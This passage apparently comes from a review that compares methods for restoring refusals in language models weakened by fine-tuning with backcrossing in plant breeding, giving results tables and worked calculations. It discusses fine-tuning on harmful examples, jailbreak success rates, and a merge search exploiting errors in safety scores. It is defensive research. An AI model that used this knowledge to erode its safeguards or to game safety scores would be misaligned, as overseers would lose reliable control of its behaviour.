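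In *SafeTune*, a software library of repair methods, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) arrange the methods that edit a finished model by how much of it they change, from the whole model down to single layers, neurons and circuits. They point out that more targeted edits depend more on locating safety correctly, and that researchers still disagree about whether safety occupies a small, separate part of the weights. A breeder who keeps only a short donor segment similarly risks leaving out the desired gene.

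### Safe LoRA: reducing the updates with low scores

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assume that the difference between an aligned model and its base model (from before alignment) indicates which directions of weight change matter for safety. For each weight matrix with a LoRA update Δ*W*, they calculate

*V* = *W*(aligned) − *W*(base)

*C* = *VV*ᵀ/‖*V*‖

where ‖*V*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in *V*. Multiplying Δ*W* by *C* gives more weight to the directions in which alignment changed the matrix most. The score is the cosine of the angle between Δ*W* and *C*Δ*W*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the score is below a threshold, Safe LoRA replaces Δ*W* with *C*Δ*W*. Otherwise it leaves the update alone. It needs no training and no examples.

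In one experiment, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models to summarise conversations, using 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers, and they put LoRA adapters on two matrices in each, for a total of 64. Papers on these methods often call each of these matrices a layer. With a threshold of 0.35, Hsu and colleagues selected seven of the 64, or 11%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they changed about 35% of the matrices.

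| Model | Version | Summary score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Aligned | 34.0% | 3.0% |
| | Fine-tuned | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| | Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Aligned | 28.7% | 6.4% |
| | Fine-tuned | 49.4% | 20.6% |
| | Safe LoRA | 49.0% | 10.3% |

(The summary score measures how many words the model's summaries share with reference summaries.)

After Llama-2 was fine-tuned on the ordinary conversations alone, Safe LoRA reduced its rate from 9.7% to 3.9% without lowering its summary score. Safe LoRA did little for Llama-3 after the same fine-tuning. The rate fell only from 7.3% to 7.0%, and the summary score fell by 1.4 points. Among the runs on harmless data alone, the rate fell most for Llama-2 trained on the Alpaca instructions, from 86.7% to 6.7%. The 86.7% figure overstates the original harm, because the test counted every response without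 a refusal phrase as a failure. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the same responses at an average of only 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Safe LoRA calls the multiplication by *C* a projection, but *C* rescales every direction, whereas the projections that Ponkshe and colleagues tested keep some directions whole and remove the others. For a square matrix with *n* rows, the scaling factors average ‖*V*‖/*n*. If typical weights are a few hundredths, the same norm for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns is roughly 100, and ‖*V*‖ should be smaller. The average factor is then below about 0.03, so Safe LoRA probably removes most of the update from each matrix it selects.

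In one experiment that supports this, Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2 on only 100 harmful examples, then applied *C* to every matrix. The model returned almost exactly to its original behaviour, with the same refusal rate and a general quality score of 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 before fine-tuning. In breeding terms, Safe LoRA seems to replace whole donor segments with the recurrent parent's DNA, and the skill survives in the matrices it leaves alone.

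### SafeMERGE: blending in a safer adapter

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same score but make a gentler change. They first train a second LoRA adapter on between 100 and 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers. Where a matrix's score is below the threshold τ, they blend its fine-tuning update, Δ*W*(f), with the safe adapter's update, Δ*W*(s):

Δ*W*(merged) = αΔ*W*(f) + (1 − α)Δ*W*(s)

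The best settings were a τ of 0.7 and an α of 0.8 for Llama-2, 0.75 and 0.8 for Llama-3.1, and 0.65 and 0.7 for Qwen-2. With these thresholds, SafeMERGE blended 28 of Llama-2's 64 matrices, 29 of Llama-3.1's 64 and 34 of Qwen-2's 56. The blended matrices kept 80% of their fine-tuning updates in the two Llama models and 70% in Qwen-2.

Djuhera and colleagues also ran Safe LoRA on the same models. These are the results after fine-tuning on GSM8K, the set of maths word problems, with harmful responses on a test called DirectHarm:

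| Model | Accuracy: aligned | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE | Harmful responses: aligned | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7% | 27.4% | 26.2% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 78.5% | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4% | 70.1% | 74.4% | 72.9% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
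| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% |

SafeMERGE made three of the four models safer than they had been before fine-tuning, which backcrossing to the aligned model could not do. The extra safety must come from the safe adapter, which on its own reduced harmful responses to between about 1% and 7%. The adapter therefore resembles a second donor more than a recurrent parent. Because it adds safety of its own, SafeMERGE's lead over Safe LoRA does not show how much the choice of matrices contributed.

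Results on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, are somewhat better evidence for merging selectively. SafeMERGE and a merge of the whole fine-tuned Llama-2 with its aligned version both left harmful responses at 8.1%, but SafeMERGE answered 72.2% of the questions correctly and the whole-model merge 64.5%. Even here, the two methods merged the fine-tuned model with different models, so selectivity may not explain the whole difference.

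### A worked example with three layers

Suppose a model has three layers, each with one small matrix, and fine-tuning changed two weights in each. Suppose alignment had changed the first weight more than the second, so that *V* has 0.4 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then ‖*V*‖ = √(0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.412, and *C* multiplies the first change by 0.16/0.412 = 0.388 and the second by 0.01/0.412 = 0.024.

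In layer 3, the fine-tuning update is (0.1, 0.3), and multiplying it by *C* gives (0.039, 0.007). The cosine is

(0.1 × 0.039 + 0.3 × 0.007) / (0.316 × 0.0395) = 0.49

where 0.316 and 0.0395 are the lengths of the two updates. The other scores come from the same calculation.

| Layer | Aligned weights | Fine-tuning update | Score | Below 0.7? | Update after SafeMERGE | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
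| 1 | (0.20, 0.40) | (0.30, 0.10) | 0.96 | No | (0.30, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 2 | (−0.10, 0.30) | (0.20, 0.20) | 0.75 | No | (0.20, 0.20) | (0.10, 0.50) |
| 3 | (0.50, −0.20) | (0.10, 0.30) | 0.49 | Yes | (0.12, 0.22) | (0.62, 0.02) |

With a threshold of 0.7, only layer 3 fails. If the safe adapter's update for that layer is (0.2, −0.1) and α is 0.8, the merged update is (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2, 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1), or (0.12, 0.22). Safe LoRA would instead use (0.04, 0.01), which reduces the second component from 0.3 to 0.01. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would also select layer 2.

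The example also shows a weakness in the score. If the update in layer 1 were (−0.3, −0.1), the opposite of the one in the table, both Δ*W* and *C*Δ*W* would change sign and the score would still be 0.96. An update that partly undoes alignment therefore gets the same score as one that strengthens it by the same amount. The score measures only how closely an update lies along the directions that alignment changed most, so it cannot distinguish updates that oppose the safety direction from those that follow it. Djuhera and colleagues nevertheless write that low scores pick out updates that are at right angles to the safety direction or opposed to it.

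### Safe Delta: a limit on the total safety loss

*Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much the weight changes from fine-tuning weaken safety, then keeps those that add most to usefulness while holding the total loss of safety within a limit. It also adds a compensation vector, a further weight change to offset the remaining loss.

The limit applies to the total loss of safety, so whether a change is kept depends on the other changes. Suppose three groups of changes would improve the task score by 5, 4 and 3 points, each reduces safety by 2 units, and the limit is 4 units. The method would keep the first two groups and discard the third, even though it does no more harm than the others. Applying a threshold to each group separately would treat all three alike.

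Lu and colleagues report that Safe Delta preserved safety on four varied datasets without reducing the benefit of harmless training data. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) obtained much less consistent results in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They fully fine-tuned six models on maths problems and tested them with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts that try to get around refusals). The attack figures are averages over these four tests.

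| Model | Successful attacks: fine-tuned | Safe Delta | Accuracy: fine-tuned | Safe Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8% | 5.6% | 41.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0% | 1.0% | 45.9% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7% | 6.5% | 21.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% | 4.6% | 12.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 3.8% | 67.3% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 4.5% | 69.8% | 64.4% |

(The two Llama-3 models trained on a harder set of problems than the others.)

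Safe Delta made all four Llama models safer but removed much of their skill. It may have removed all the skill Llama-2-7B had gained from fine-tuning, since Djuhera and colleagues measured an accuracy of 22.7% on the same problems before any fine-tuning, though with different prompts. Safe Delta changed almost nothing in Qwen-2.5-7B. Kim and colleagues tested Safe Delta as a rival to their own method, and a different limit might have worked better. A developer would probably need to set that limit separately for each model.

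### Choosing attention heads by conflict

Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE and Safe Delta all edit an update after fine-tuning. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead use a score to decide which attention heads to train. Attention heads are the small units that determine which earlier parts of a text a model draws on at each step. The team used their method, CAST, to add safety to ordinary chat models, so their results show whether the score identifies good places for a change, but not whether CAST can restore refusals in a model that has lost them.

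For each head, they calculate one gradient from 500 harmful prompts and another from 500 general knowledge questions. They also switch the head off and record how much the model's refusals and its general accuracy change. The conflict score is

(1 − cos(*g*(safety), *g*(utility)))/2 × e^(*H*(utility) − *H*(safety))

where the *g*s are the gradients and the *H*s are the head's percentile ranks for the effects of switching it off, from 0 to 1. The first factor is 0 when both kinds of training would push the weights the same way and 1 when they would push in opposite directions. Unlike the score in Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, this one does detect opposition.

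Suppose two heads both have a first factor of 0.6. One ranks at 0.9 for general accuracy and 0.4 for refusals, so its score is 0.6 × e^0.5, or 0.99. The other has those ranks reversed, so its score is 0.6 × e^(−0.5), or 0.36. Safety training applied to the lower-scoring head should do less damage to general ability.

CAST ranks the heads and trains only the 25% with the lowest scores, rather than using a fixed threshold. Cai and colleagues compared this with training all the heads, the 25% with the highest scores, and a random 25%, using 10,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The table gives average scores on four tests of general ability and three of safety.

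| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B: general | Safety | Qwen2.5-7B: general | Safety | Mistral-7B: general | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 66.1% | 67.2% | 76.9% | 57.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% |
| All | 36.8% | 90.6% | 49.9% | 88.7% | 26.1% | 73.0% |
| Random 25% | 57.8% | 94.4% | 70.5% | 78.6% | 30.9% | 66.1% |
| Highest-scoring 25% | 56.0% | 91.8% | 54.8% | 77.3% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
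| Lowest-scoring 25% | 61.3% | 92.6% | 73.3% | 81.5% | 32.5% | 65.1% |

Most of the benefit came from training fewer heads. In Llama, training a random quarter of the heads instead of all of them improved general ability by 21 points, and choosing the lowest-scoring quarter added another 3.5. The corresponding gains were 20.6 and 2.8 points in Qwen and 4.8 and 1.7 in Mistral. Compared with training random heads, training the lowest-scoring ones left safety slightly lower in Llama and Mistral and slightly higher in Qwen.

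The score is still somewhat informative. In all three models, restoring the highest-scoring heads reduced general ability more than restoring random heads did, and restoring the lowest-scoring heads reduced it less. Across groups of heads, the correlation between average score and ability lost per unit of safety gained was between 0.73 and 0.95.

### Do the scores predict behaviour?

A good result after a repair does not prove that the score chose the right weights. SafeMERGE might work nearly as well with other matrices, because its safe adapter could reduce harm wherever a developer blends it in. Djuhera and colleagues found that merging as few as eight matrices reduced harm substantially, but this could happen whether or not the score chose the right ones. Their main comparison does not include a run that merges the same number of randomly chosen matrices, the kind of control that Cai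 and colleagues used for attention heads.

They compared the cosine with Euclidean distance, which depends on how far the weights moved as well as on the direction. Choosing matrices by distance left Llama-3.1 with 17.4% harmful responses and an accuracy of 42.1%, compared with 8.8% and 78.5% for the cosine. But 42.1% is also far below the aligned model's 73.8%. Restoring too many matrices would normally bring accuracy back towards the aligned model's level, so something else probably went wrong in the distance run. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the cosine measures safety.

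Ponkshe and colleagues' results also count against the assumption behind the cosine, because the directions they took from the same difference between aligned and base models were not specific to safety.

Other ways of locating safety in a model can fail badly. Kim and colleagues tested SN-Tune, an existing method that identifies neurons that seem critical to safety and freezes them during fine-tuning. After SN-Tune, 54.4% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded, compared with 9.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The other five models also became less safe. Learning rates differed between methods, so the choice of neurons may not fully explain the results, but freezing the supposed safety neurons did not keep the models safe.

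Results from their own method, WSR-Tune, suggest that part of the difficulty comes from assessing weights one at a time. In a version of Llama-2-7B with extra safety training, attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing the 10% of weights that seemed most relevant to safety reduced this to 34.0%, and freezing half of all weights reduced it to 18.4%. WSR-Tune first rewrites each matrix as a combination of directions found from the model's internal activity on harmful requests and refusals. Freezing 10% of the values in that form reduced the success rate to 14.7%.

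WSR-Tune's advantage was smaller in a separate test on the ordinary Llama-2 chat model. Attacks succeeded 6.9% of the time with WSR-Tune and 9.2% of the time when important weights were frozen in their usual form, while task accuracy was 39.0% and 40.4%, respectively. The apparent location of safety in a network depends partly on the coordinates the researcher chooses, unlike the position of a stretch of chromosome, which does not depend on how a breeder describes it.

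Gilestro's experiment on merging skills, rather than restoring safety, shows how a weight score can look reliable and then fail. It used 39 pairs of specialist language models from 13 training set-ups, each repeated with three random seeds. Some parent models had learned contradictory answers to the same prompts, some had trained on the same prompts without contradiction, and some had trained for different lengths of time on separate tasks. Gilestro took six measurements before each merge and compared them with the merge penalty, which is the accuracy lost by using the merged model instead of sending each task to the parent trained for it.

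Disagreement between the parents on shared questions was the best guide, with a rank correlation of 0.45. When Gilestro predicted each set-up from the other twelve, the correlation was still about 0.35 to 0.40. Counting only the questions where both parents were confident barely changed the correlation.

The cosine between the parents' updates at first seemed better, with a correlation of 0.60. But the correlation fell to 0.03 after the addition of pairs that shared prompts without contradicting each other, because the cosine had reflected shared training data. It is therefore no basis for choosing weights. With only 39 pairs, the differences between individual measures are not statistically significant, and disagreement may not be better than all the alternatives.

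Plant geneticists face the same problem when most of the disease-resistant varieties in a collection come from one region. Any marker common in that region will then seem to predict resistance, even if it is on a different chromosome from the resistance gene. Crossing the plants exposes the mistake, because the marker and the resistance are no longer always inherited together.

In Gilestro's experiment, the weight cosine reflected the parents' history fairly well but predicted the effect of a merge poorly. A DNA marker reliably records history, and once a breeder has confirmed that it lies near the gene, genetics explains why it works and how often it will fail. A weight score has no comparable mechanism behind it, so it is a hypothesis about function that the developer has to test on each model and task.

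One test would be to restore the same number of matrices in each of three copies of the model, using those scored as most damaged in the first, those scored as least damaged in the second, and a random set in the third. The developer would then compare the three models' safety rates and task accuracy. If restoring the matrices scored as most damaged works no better than restoring a random set, the score is not helping.

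All that testing defeats part of the purpose of a marker, which is to save the breeder from growing every plant to maturity. A weight score saves work only if a threshold chosen for one task also works for the next. Djuhera and colleagues found that their best thresholds stayed between about 0.6 and 0.8 across models and tasks, which is encouraging. But Hsu and colleagues, using the same score on the same Llama-2 model, chose 0.35 for summarising conversations. Hsu's method changes each matrix more drastically, which may be why it needed to select fewer matrices.

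## Number of candidates, order of selection and repeated rounds

Markers help a breeder only if the plants differ. Recombination makes every seedling different, so a breeder with more seedlings can find better ones. Merging two models at a fixed ratio produces no such variety, so a developer has to create different candidates on purpose and then determine which are good and which only scored well by chance.

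### How many plants a breeder needs

Suppose each plant has a probability *p* of being the kind the breeder wants. The chance that all *n* plants are of the wrong kind is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one good plant is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Solving for *n* gives the number of plants needed:

*n* = ln(1 − *P*)/ln(1 − *p*)

About one gene carrier in 100 has a crossover within 1 cM of the gene on a given side. For a 99% chance of finding at least one such plant, the breeder needs ln(0.01)/ln(0.99), or 459 carriers. Only about one carrier in 10,000 has crossovers within 1 cM on both sides, which raises the number to about 46,000. Since half the seedlings don't inherit the gene, the breeder would have to grow about 92,000 seedlings.

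Breeders therefore fix one side at a time. In the first generation they can accept a crossover on either side, so they need about 230 carriers. In the next generation they need 459 carriers to find a crossover on the other side. The two steps need about 690 carriers instead of 46,000, and the chance that both succeed is still 98%.

In *Minimum Sample Size and Optimal Positioning of Flanking Markers in Marker-Assisted Backcrossing*, Frisch, Bohn and Melchinger (1999) calculated how many plants are needed when the markers are more distant. Their *p* includes the one-in-two chance that a plant carries the gene, so their totals include plants without it. With markers 5 cM away on each side, finding both crossovers in one generation takes 4,066 plants. Finding them in successive generations takes 100 plants in the first and 192 in the second.

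A rice programme followed this pattern. *Marker assisted improvement of low soil phosphorus tolerance* describes moving *Pup1*, a chromosome region that helps rice grow in soil with little phosphorus, into an improved version of Samba Mahsuri. The markers were 5 to 6 cM from *Pup1* on each side. In BC1 the breeders found crossovers on one side only, which they attribute partly to having too few plants. They chose one of these plants and found the crossover on the other side in BC2.

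### Which donor DNA to remove first

With a limited number of plants per generation, breeders must decide when to select against donor DNA near the gene and when to select against it elsewhere. Peng and colleagues compared schedules for doing this in their simulated maize. They wanted to put 15 genes into one hybrid with at most 120 cM of donor DNA in total, or 8 cM per gene. They wanted only about 1 cM of those 8 to lie in the 20 cM region around each gene. Each schedule below has five backcrosses, with 400 plants in each generation and four kept as parents.

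| Selection over five backcrosses | Donor DNA in total | Near the gene | Marker tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the gene once, then whole genome four times | 14.83 cM | 7.81 cM | 166,000 |
| Near the gene twice, then whole genome three times | 8.65 cM | 3.43 cM | 130,000 |
| Near the gene three times, then whole genome twice | 7.86 cM | 1.68 cM | 94,000 |
| Near the gene four times, then whole genome once | 19.17 cM | 1.27 cM | 58,000 |
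| Both in every generation | 17.85 cM | 1.42 cM | 222,000 |

Only the schedule with three rounds of selection near the gene and two on the whole genome met the 8 cM limit. Selecting for both in every generation used more than twice as many marker tests and left more than twice as much donor DNA. Under this combined schedule, Peng and colleagues first picked the eight plants with the least donor DNA near the gene, then kept the four of those with the least in the rest of the genome, which is weak selection.

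The best schedule still left 1.68 cM near the gene. Using 600 plants instead of 400 in the first three generations reduced this to 1.18 cM, and using 1,000 reduced it to 1.07 cM. The first 200 extra plants per generation therefore helped much more than the next 400. A sixth backcross would also have reached the target, but Peng and colleagues note that an extra generation can delay a commercial variety by a year.

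They give two reasons for selecting near the gene first. First, plants differ most in the early generations, so rare crossovers are easier to exploit then. Second, later crosses remove donor DNA elsewhere even without markers, but remove little of it near the gene. Their simulations do not fully test the rule, because no simulated schedule put whole-genome selection before selection near the gene. Earlier studies also differed on timing, and some recommended marker selection mainly in the later generations.

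*Rapid and Targeted Introgression of Genes into Popular Wheat Cultivars* reports recovering 97% of the recurrent parent's genome in two backcrosses, compared with the 87.5% expected without selection. Reducing linkage drag was the most difficult part, which supports the view that donor DNA near the gene is harder to remove than donor DNA elsewhere. The resulting line yielded at least as much grain as the recurrent parent.

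### Raising the recombination rate

Breeders can also find more crossovers by making them more common. Tourrette, Falque and Martin (2021) simulated this in *Enhancing backcross programs through increased recombination*, using *Brassica rapa*, the species that includes turnip and Chinese cabbage. In each generation, they simulated 400 plants and kept the best one. They selected for a close crossover in the first two backcrosses, one side at a time, and for the least donor DNA overall in the third. They then self-pollinated the chosen plant.

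They modelled two real techniques for increasing crossovers. Disabling the genes that limit crossovers raises the rate by roughly the same factor along the whole chromosome. Giving plants an unusual number of chromosomes also raises the rate about thirtyfold where crossovers are normally rare. The results depended on where the wanted gene was.

| Wanted gene's region | Recombination | Donor segment (million DNA letters) | Donor DNA in the genome |
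|---|---|---|---|
| Few crossovers | Normal | 5.3 | 2.3% |
| | Limiting genes disabled | 3.4 | 2.0% |
| | Unusual chromosome number | 0.48 | 1.0% |
| Many crossovers | Normal | 0.07 | 0.06% |
| | Limiting genes disabled | 0.02 | 0.45% |
| | Unusual chromosome number | 0.03 | 0.73% |

In the region with few crossovers, the unusual chromosome number shortened the donor segment about tenfold. In the region with many crossovers, both techniques shortened it further but left much more donor DNA in the rest of the genome. Extra crossovers break the donor's chromosomes into many small pieces, and a breeder has to find plants that have lost all these pieces.

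Tourrette and colleagues also tried returning to normal recombination after the first two backcrosses. With the unusual chromosome number, this reduced the final donor share from 1.0% to 0.7% in the region with few crossovers. In the other region, it fell from 0.7% to 0.4%, still well above the 0.06% reached with normal recombination throughout.

### Creating variation among models

A developer can get different candidates by varying the merging ratio, using a different ratio in each layer, or repeating the fine-tuning with different data or random seeds.

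The developer can build a rare combination directly instead of waiting for it to occur by chance. If the best model takes its first ten layers from the aligned model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, the developer can build it immediately. The difficulty is knowing which combination to build. With ten possible ratios in each of 32 layers, there are 10^32 candidates, and Song and Zheng point out that the number of combinations grows very quickly with a model's depth. Dividing an update into smaller pieces may separate skill from harm more cleanly, but it leaves more pieces to sort, a drawback similar to that of extra recombination.

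The population formula still applies if the developer makes candidates at random. If one in 100 meets the targets for both skill and safety, 459 candidates give a 99% chance of including a good one. Testing each candidate on 300 task questions and 200 harmful requests means generating and scoring 229,500 responses. Unlike a breeder with a genetic map, the developer does not know this proportion, *p*, in advance. If only one candidate in 10,000 is good enough, the same 99% chance requires about 23 million responses.

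### Searching with evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm uses the scores of earlier candidates to choose the next ones. Minut and colleagues built Mergenetic, a software library with 19 such algorithms and six ways of merging. A search begins with random merging recipes, which set values such as the proportion to take from each model. The software builds the merged models, scores them, picks the better recipes as parents, and combines and alters these to make new recipes. It repeats this cycle.

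Repeated scoring takes most of the computation, so Mergenetic can score candidates on a small sample of questions. In one demonstration, Minut and colleagues merged an English mathematics model with a Japanese one, using only 100 questions to guide the search. The merged model was 10–20% more accurate on Japanese maths problems than either parent. Song and Zheng describe testing candidates roughly at first and more thoroughly later, which also reduces computation. Breeders do something similar when they test all the seedlings for the wanted gene and only the carriers for other markers.

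When developers search for a model that is both safe and skilled, a single combined score can hide a poor result on one of those goals. *Model Merging* (2026) instead describes searching for the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose candidate A has a task accuracy of 80% and a safety rate of 90%, B has 76% and 97%, and C has 75% and 95%. B beats C, but neither A nor B beats the other, so the developer has to choose between them.

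Zhang, Ye and colleagues make the biological comparison explicit in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025; ACL proceedings, 2026). They trained ten specialist LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-2B-It, mixed them at random to form a population of ten, and ran ten rounds of selection for each task, scoring candidates on 200 questions. Their "crossover" is a weighted average of two parents. If the parents score 60% and 40%, the offspring's weights are 0.6 of the first parent's plus 0.4 of the second's. This is blending inheritance, unlike crossover in plants. Mutation adds small random changes to some weights.

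On the GSM8K maths problems, the best specialist scored 40.8% and the evolved model 49.3%. An extended version, which also moved models towards the best performers and combined the answers of the top three, reached 51.2%. Replacing selection with random choice in the extended version reduced performance by an average of 14.7% across three tasks, while removing crossover reduced it by 3.7% and removing mutation by 4.7%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on choosing well among the candidates, as it does in backcrossing, although the experiments did not test safety.

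Two other projects did include safety in the search. *EvoPref* (2026) scored candidates partly with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and acknowledges that automatic scores capture alignment imperfectly. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) combines expert models to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, and warns that a search can exploit errors in the scores. It also states that no combination can be safer than the experts allow. A developer who merges an aligned model with its fine-tuned version can reasonably expect this limit to hold, but it may not be strict, since Farn and colleagues found that merged models sometimes beat both parents at a task.

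### Alternating training and merging

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues, 2024) describes Branch-and-Merge, a method that merges models during training. It divides the training data into slices, trains two copies of a model on different slices, and averages the copies. The average is the starting point for the next two slices. The aim was to adapt mainly English-language models to Bulgarian or German while preserving what they had already learned.

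The reasoning is that each training run makes a useful change plus some random error. Averaging *K* runs keeps the shared change and divides the typical size of the error by √*K*, so two runs leave about 71% of it. These are the results for Llama-3-8B and Bulgarian, where a rise in English prediction error indicates forgetting:

| Training | Bulgarian tests | English tests | English prediction error |
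|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 44.2% | 63.9% | 2.042 |
| Standard | 53.1% | 64.8% | 2.138 |
| Standard, half the learning rate | 52.6% | 65.1% | 2.098 |
| Branch-and-Merge | 53.4% | 66.2% | 2.097 |

Branch-and-Merge reduced the rise in prediction error by over 40%. Halving the learning rate reduced it by almost exactly the same amount, and both methods changed the weights about 66% as much as standard training did. Merging taught the model slightly more Bulgarian than halving the learning rate did, and led to better results on the English tests.

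Repeating the cycle did not clearly help. In a smaller experiment with a fixed amount of data, the model scored 52.0% in Bulgarian and 67.0% in English after one round of training and merging, and 51.9% and 66.8% after two. Branch-and-Merge differs from backcrossing because it merges sibling models and never returns to the original model. Alexandrov and colleagues measured forgetting of English, not loss of refusals.

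### When the best score is luck

When a developer tests many candidates, the one with the best score can look safer than it is, even if every test is fair. Suppose a developer has 100 equally safe candidates, each giving a harmful response to 5% of harmful requests. The developer tests each on 200 of these requests and picks the one with the fewest failures. A typical candidate will fail about 10 times, but some will fail fewer times by chance.

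The probability that a given candidate fails at most four times is about 2.6%. If the candidates' results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.026)^100 ≈ 93%

The breeder's population formula also applies here, except that the rare find is a misleading score. The winner will most often fail three or four of its 200 requests, an apparent rate of 1.5% to 2%, although its real rate is still 5%. Candidates from the same two parents will tend to fail on the same requests, which reduces this effect. Testing each candidate on 2,000 requests would also reduce it, raising the winner's apparent rate to about 3.8%.

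The remedy is to test the chosen model on new requests. Let *q* be its real failure rate. The developer chose it using only the old requests, so its luck on those has no influence on the new ones, and its expected number of failures on *m* new requests is *mq*. In the example, that is 200 × 0.05, or 10. This holds however many candidates the developer tried, provided that the new requests played no part in the choice. If the model does badly and the developer tries the runner-up on the same requests, they have become part of the selection and the developer needs another new set. (How many requests it takes to rule out rare failures is a separate question.)

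Mergenetic follows this approach by testing its final models on unseen questions. The published algorithm of Zhang and colleagues is less clear. It scores the final population on the test questions and updates the best model before returning it, which would let the test influence which model is chosen. Choosing the top scorer among ten independent, equally good models on 1,000 questions could add about 2.4 percentage points to a score near 50%, which is too little to explain the whole gain of 8.5 points on GSM8K.

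Even a simple rule for accepting merges needs a final test on separate questions. Gilestro's method could reject a merge that lowered a model's validation score, and Gilestro measured final accuracy on questions outside the validation set.

### Does the order of repairs matter for models?

Breeders remove the hardest drag first, but no one appears to have published a test of this rule in models that have lost safety. Alexandrov and colleagues varied the contents of each data slice but did not compare orders for removing harmful behaviours.

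The reasons behind the rule mostly don't apply to fine-tuned models. A breeder loses variation with each generation and may not get another chance to find a rare crossover, whereas a developer can keep every earlier model and return to it. The rest of the damage also doesn't disappear by itself while the developer works on the hardest part. If the repair only restores chosen weights to their aligned values, the order makes no difference, so restoring layer 5 before layer 20 gives the same model as restoring it after.

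Order can matter when the developer trains the model between repairs, because each round of training starts from different weights and may undo earlier repairs. The closest evidence comes from Plaut's experiments with tool-using agents, where safety survived later helpfulness training much better than helpfulness survived later safety training. But those experiments compared two goals rather than an easy and a hard repair. To test this directly, a developer could start with a fine-tuned model that has two kinds of harmful behaviour, one harder to remove than the other, and train them away in both orders with the same total training.

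## Repairing safety directly instead of crossing back

A backcross can only recombine DNA that the two parents already have. If neither the elite variety nor the donor has a particular resistance gene, no number of crosses will produce it. Further training, however, can give a model's weights values found in neither the aligned model nor the fine-tuned one. Some repairs that do this restore safety with much less loss of skill than merging or filtering the update.

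### Inserting or editing a gene

Plant geneticists can also go beyond the two parents. They can insert a gene from another organism into a plant's cells, or edit the plant's own DNA at a chosen place with a tool such as CRISPR, and then grow whole plants from the altered cells. The researchers who removed the growth penalty from mildew-resistant wheat edited elite varieties this way. Editing an elite variety directly requires no donor parent, so there is no linkage drag to remove.

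Many engineered maize traits still reach farmers through backcrossing. Some commercial lines regrow poorly from altered cells, so geneticists insert the gene into a line that regrows well, and breeders then backcross the gene into the lines they want to sell. This also lets a company test one insertion thoroughly and use it in many varieties. The maize simulations by Peng and colleagues modelled such a programme.

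A developer can train any model whose weights are available, so AI has no equivalent of a plant variety that will not regrow. But a company that fine-tunes models for thousands of customers would still like to prepare one repair and use it on every model.

### Adding a fixed safety vector

One such repair is a safety patch, a weight change that the developer adds to a fine-tuned model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe how two earlier methods, RESTA and EnchTable, make one. The developer trains a copy of the aligned model on harmful answers until it is unsafe, then subtracts its weights from the aligned model's:

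*v* = θ − θ(unsafe)

This safety vector, *v*, is the change that would turn the unsafe copy back into the aligned model. The developer adds it to the fine-tuned weights:

θ + Δθ + λ*v*

Here λ sets the strength of the patch. In merging, λ was the share of the update that the model kept, but this formula keeps the whole update and adds the patch to it.

In the earlier example of two weights, fine-tuning raised the first from 0.20 to 0.28, which helped with the skill, and lowered the second from 0.50 to 0.42, which weakened refusals. Suppose harmful training moves the aligned model's weights to 0.22 and 0.40. Then *v* is (−0.02, 0.10), and adding 0.8*v* to the fine-tuned weights gives 0.264 and 0.50. This restores the second weight to its original value while keeping 80% of the change in the first, which averaging could not achieve. A patch can also be too strong. If λ is 4, the first weight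 returns to 0.20 and the model loses the skill.

Li and colleagues measured this loss of task accuracy for a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. The company cannot foresee the uploads, so it uses the same λ for everyone. They tested RESTA on one model fine-tuned on 500 harmful examples and another fine-tuned on harmless summaries of conversations. As they increased λ, the first model's safety rate rose from 10.5% to 74.4%. The λ that produced the 74.4% safety rate reduced the second model's task accuracy, measured by its summary score, from 50.4% to 6.3%.

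The test is hard because the two models need very different amounts of repair. A developer fixing only the harmless model could choose a smaller λ. The comparison also measures safety on one model and accuracy on the other, so it does not show how much skill a single model loses as it becomes safer.

### Training the patch instead

TRACE replaces the fixed vector with a patch that the developer trains. The patch is a LoRA adapter, and training alternates between two steps.

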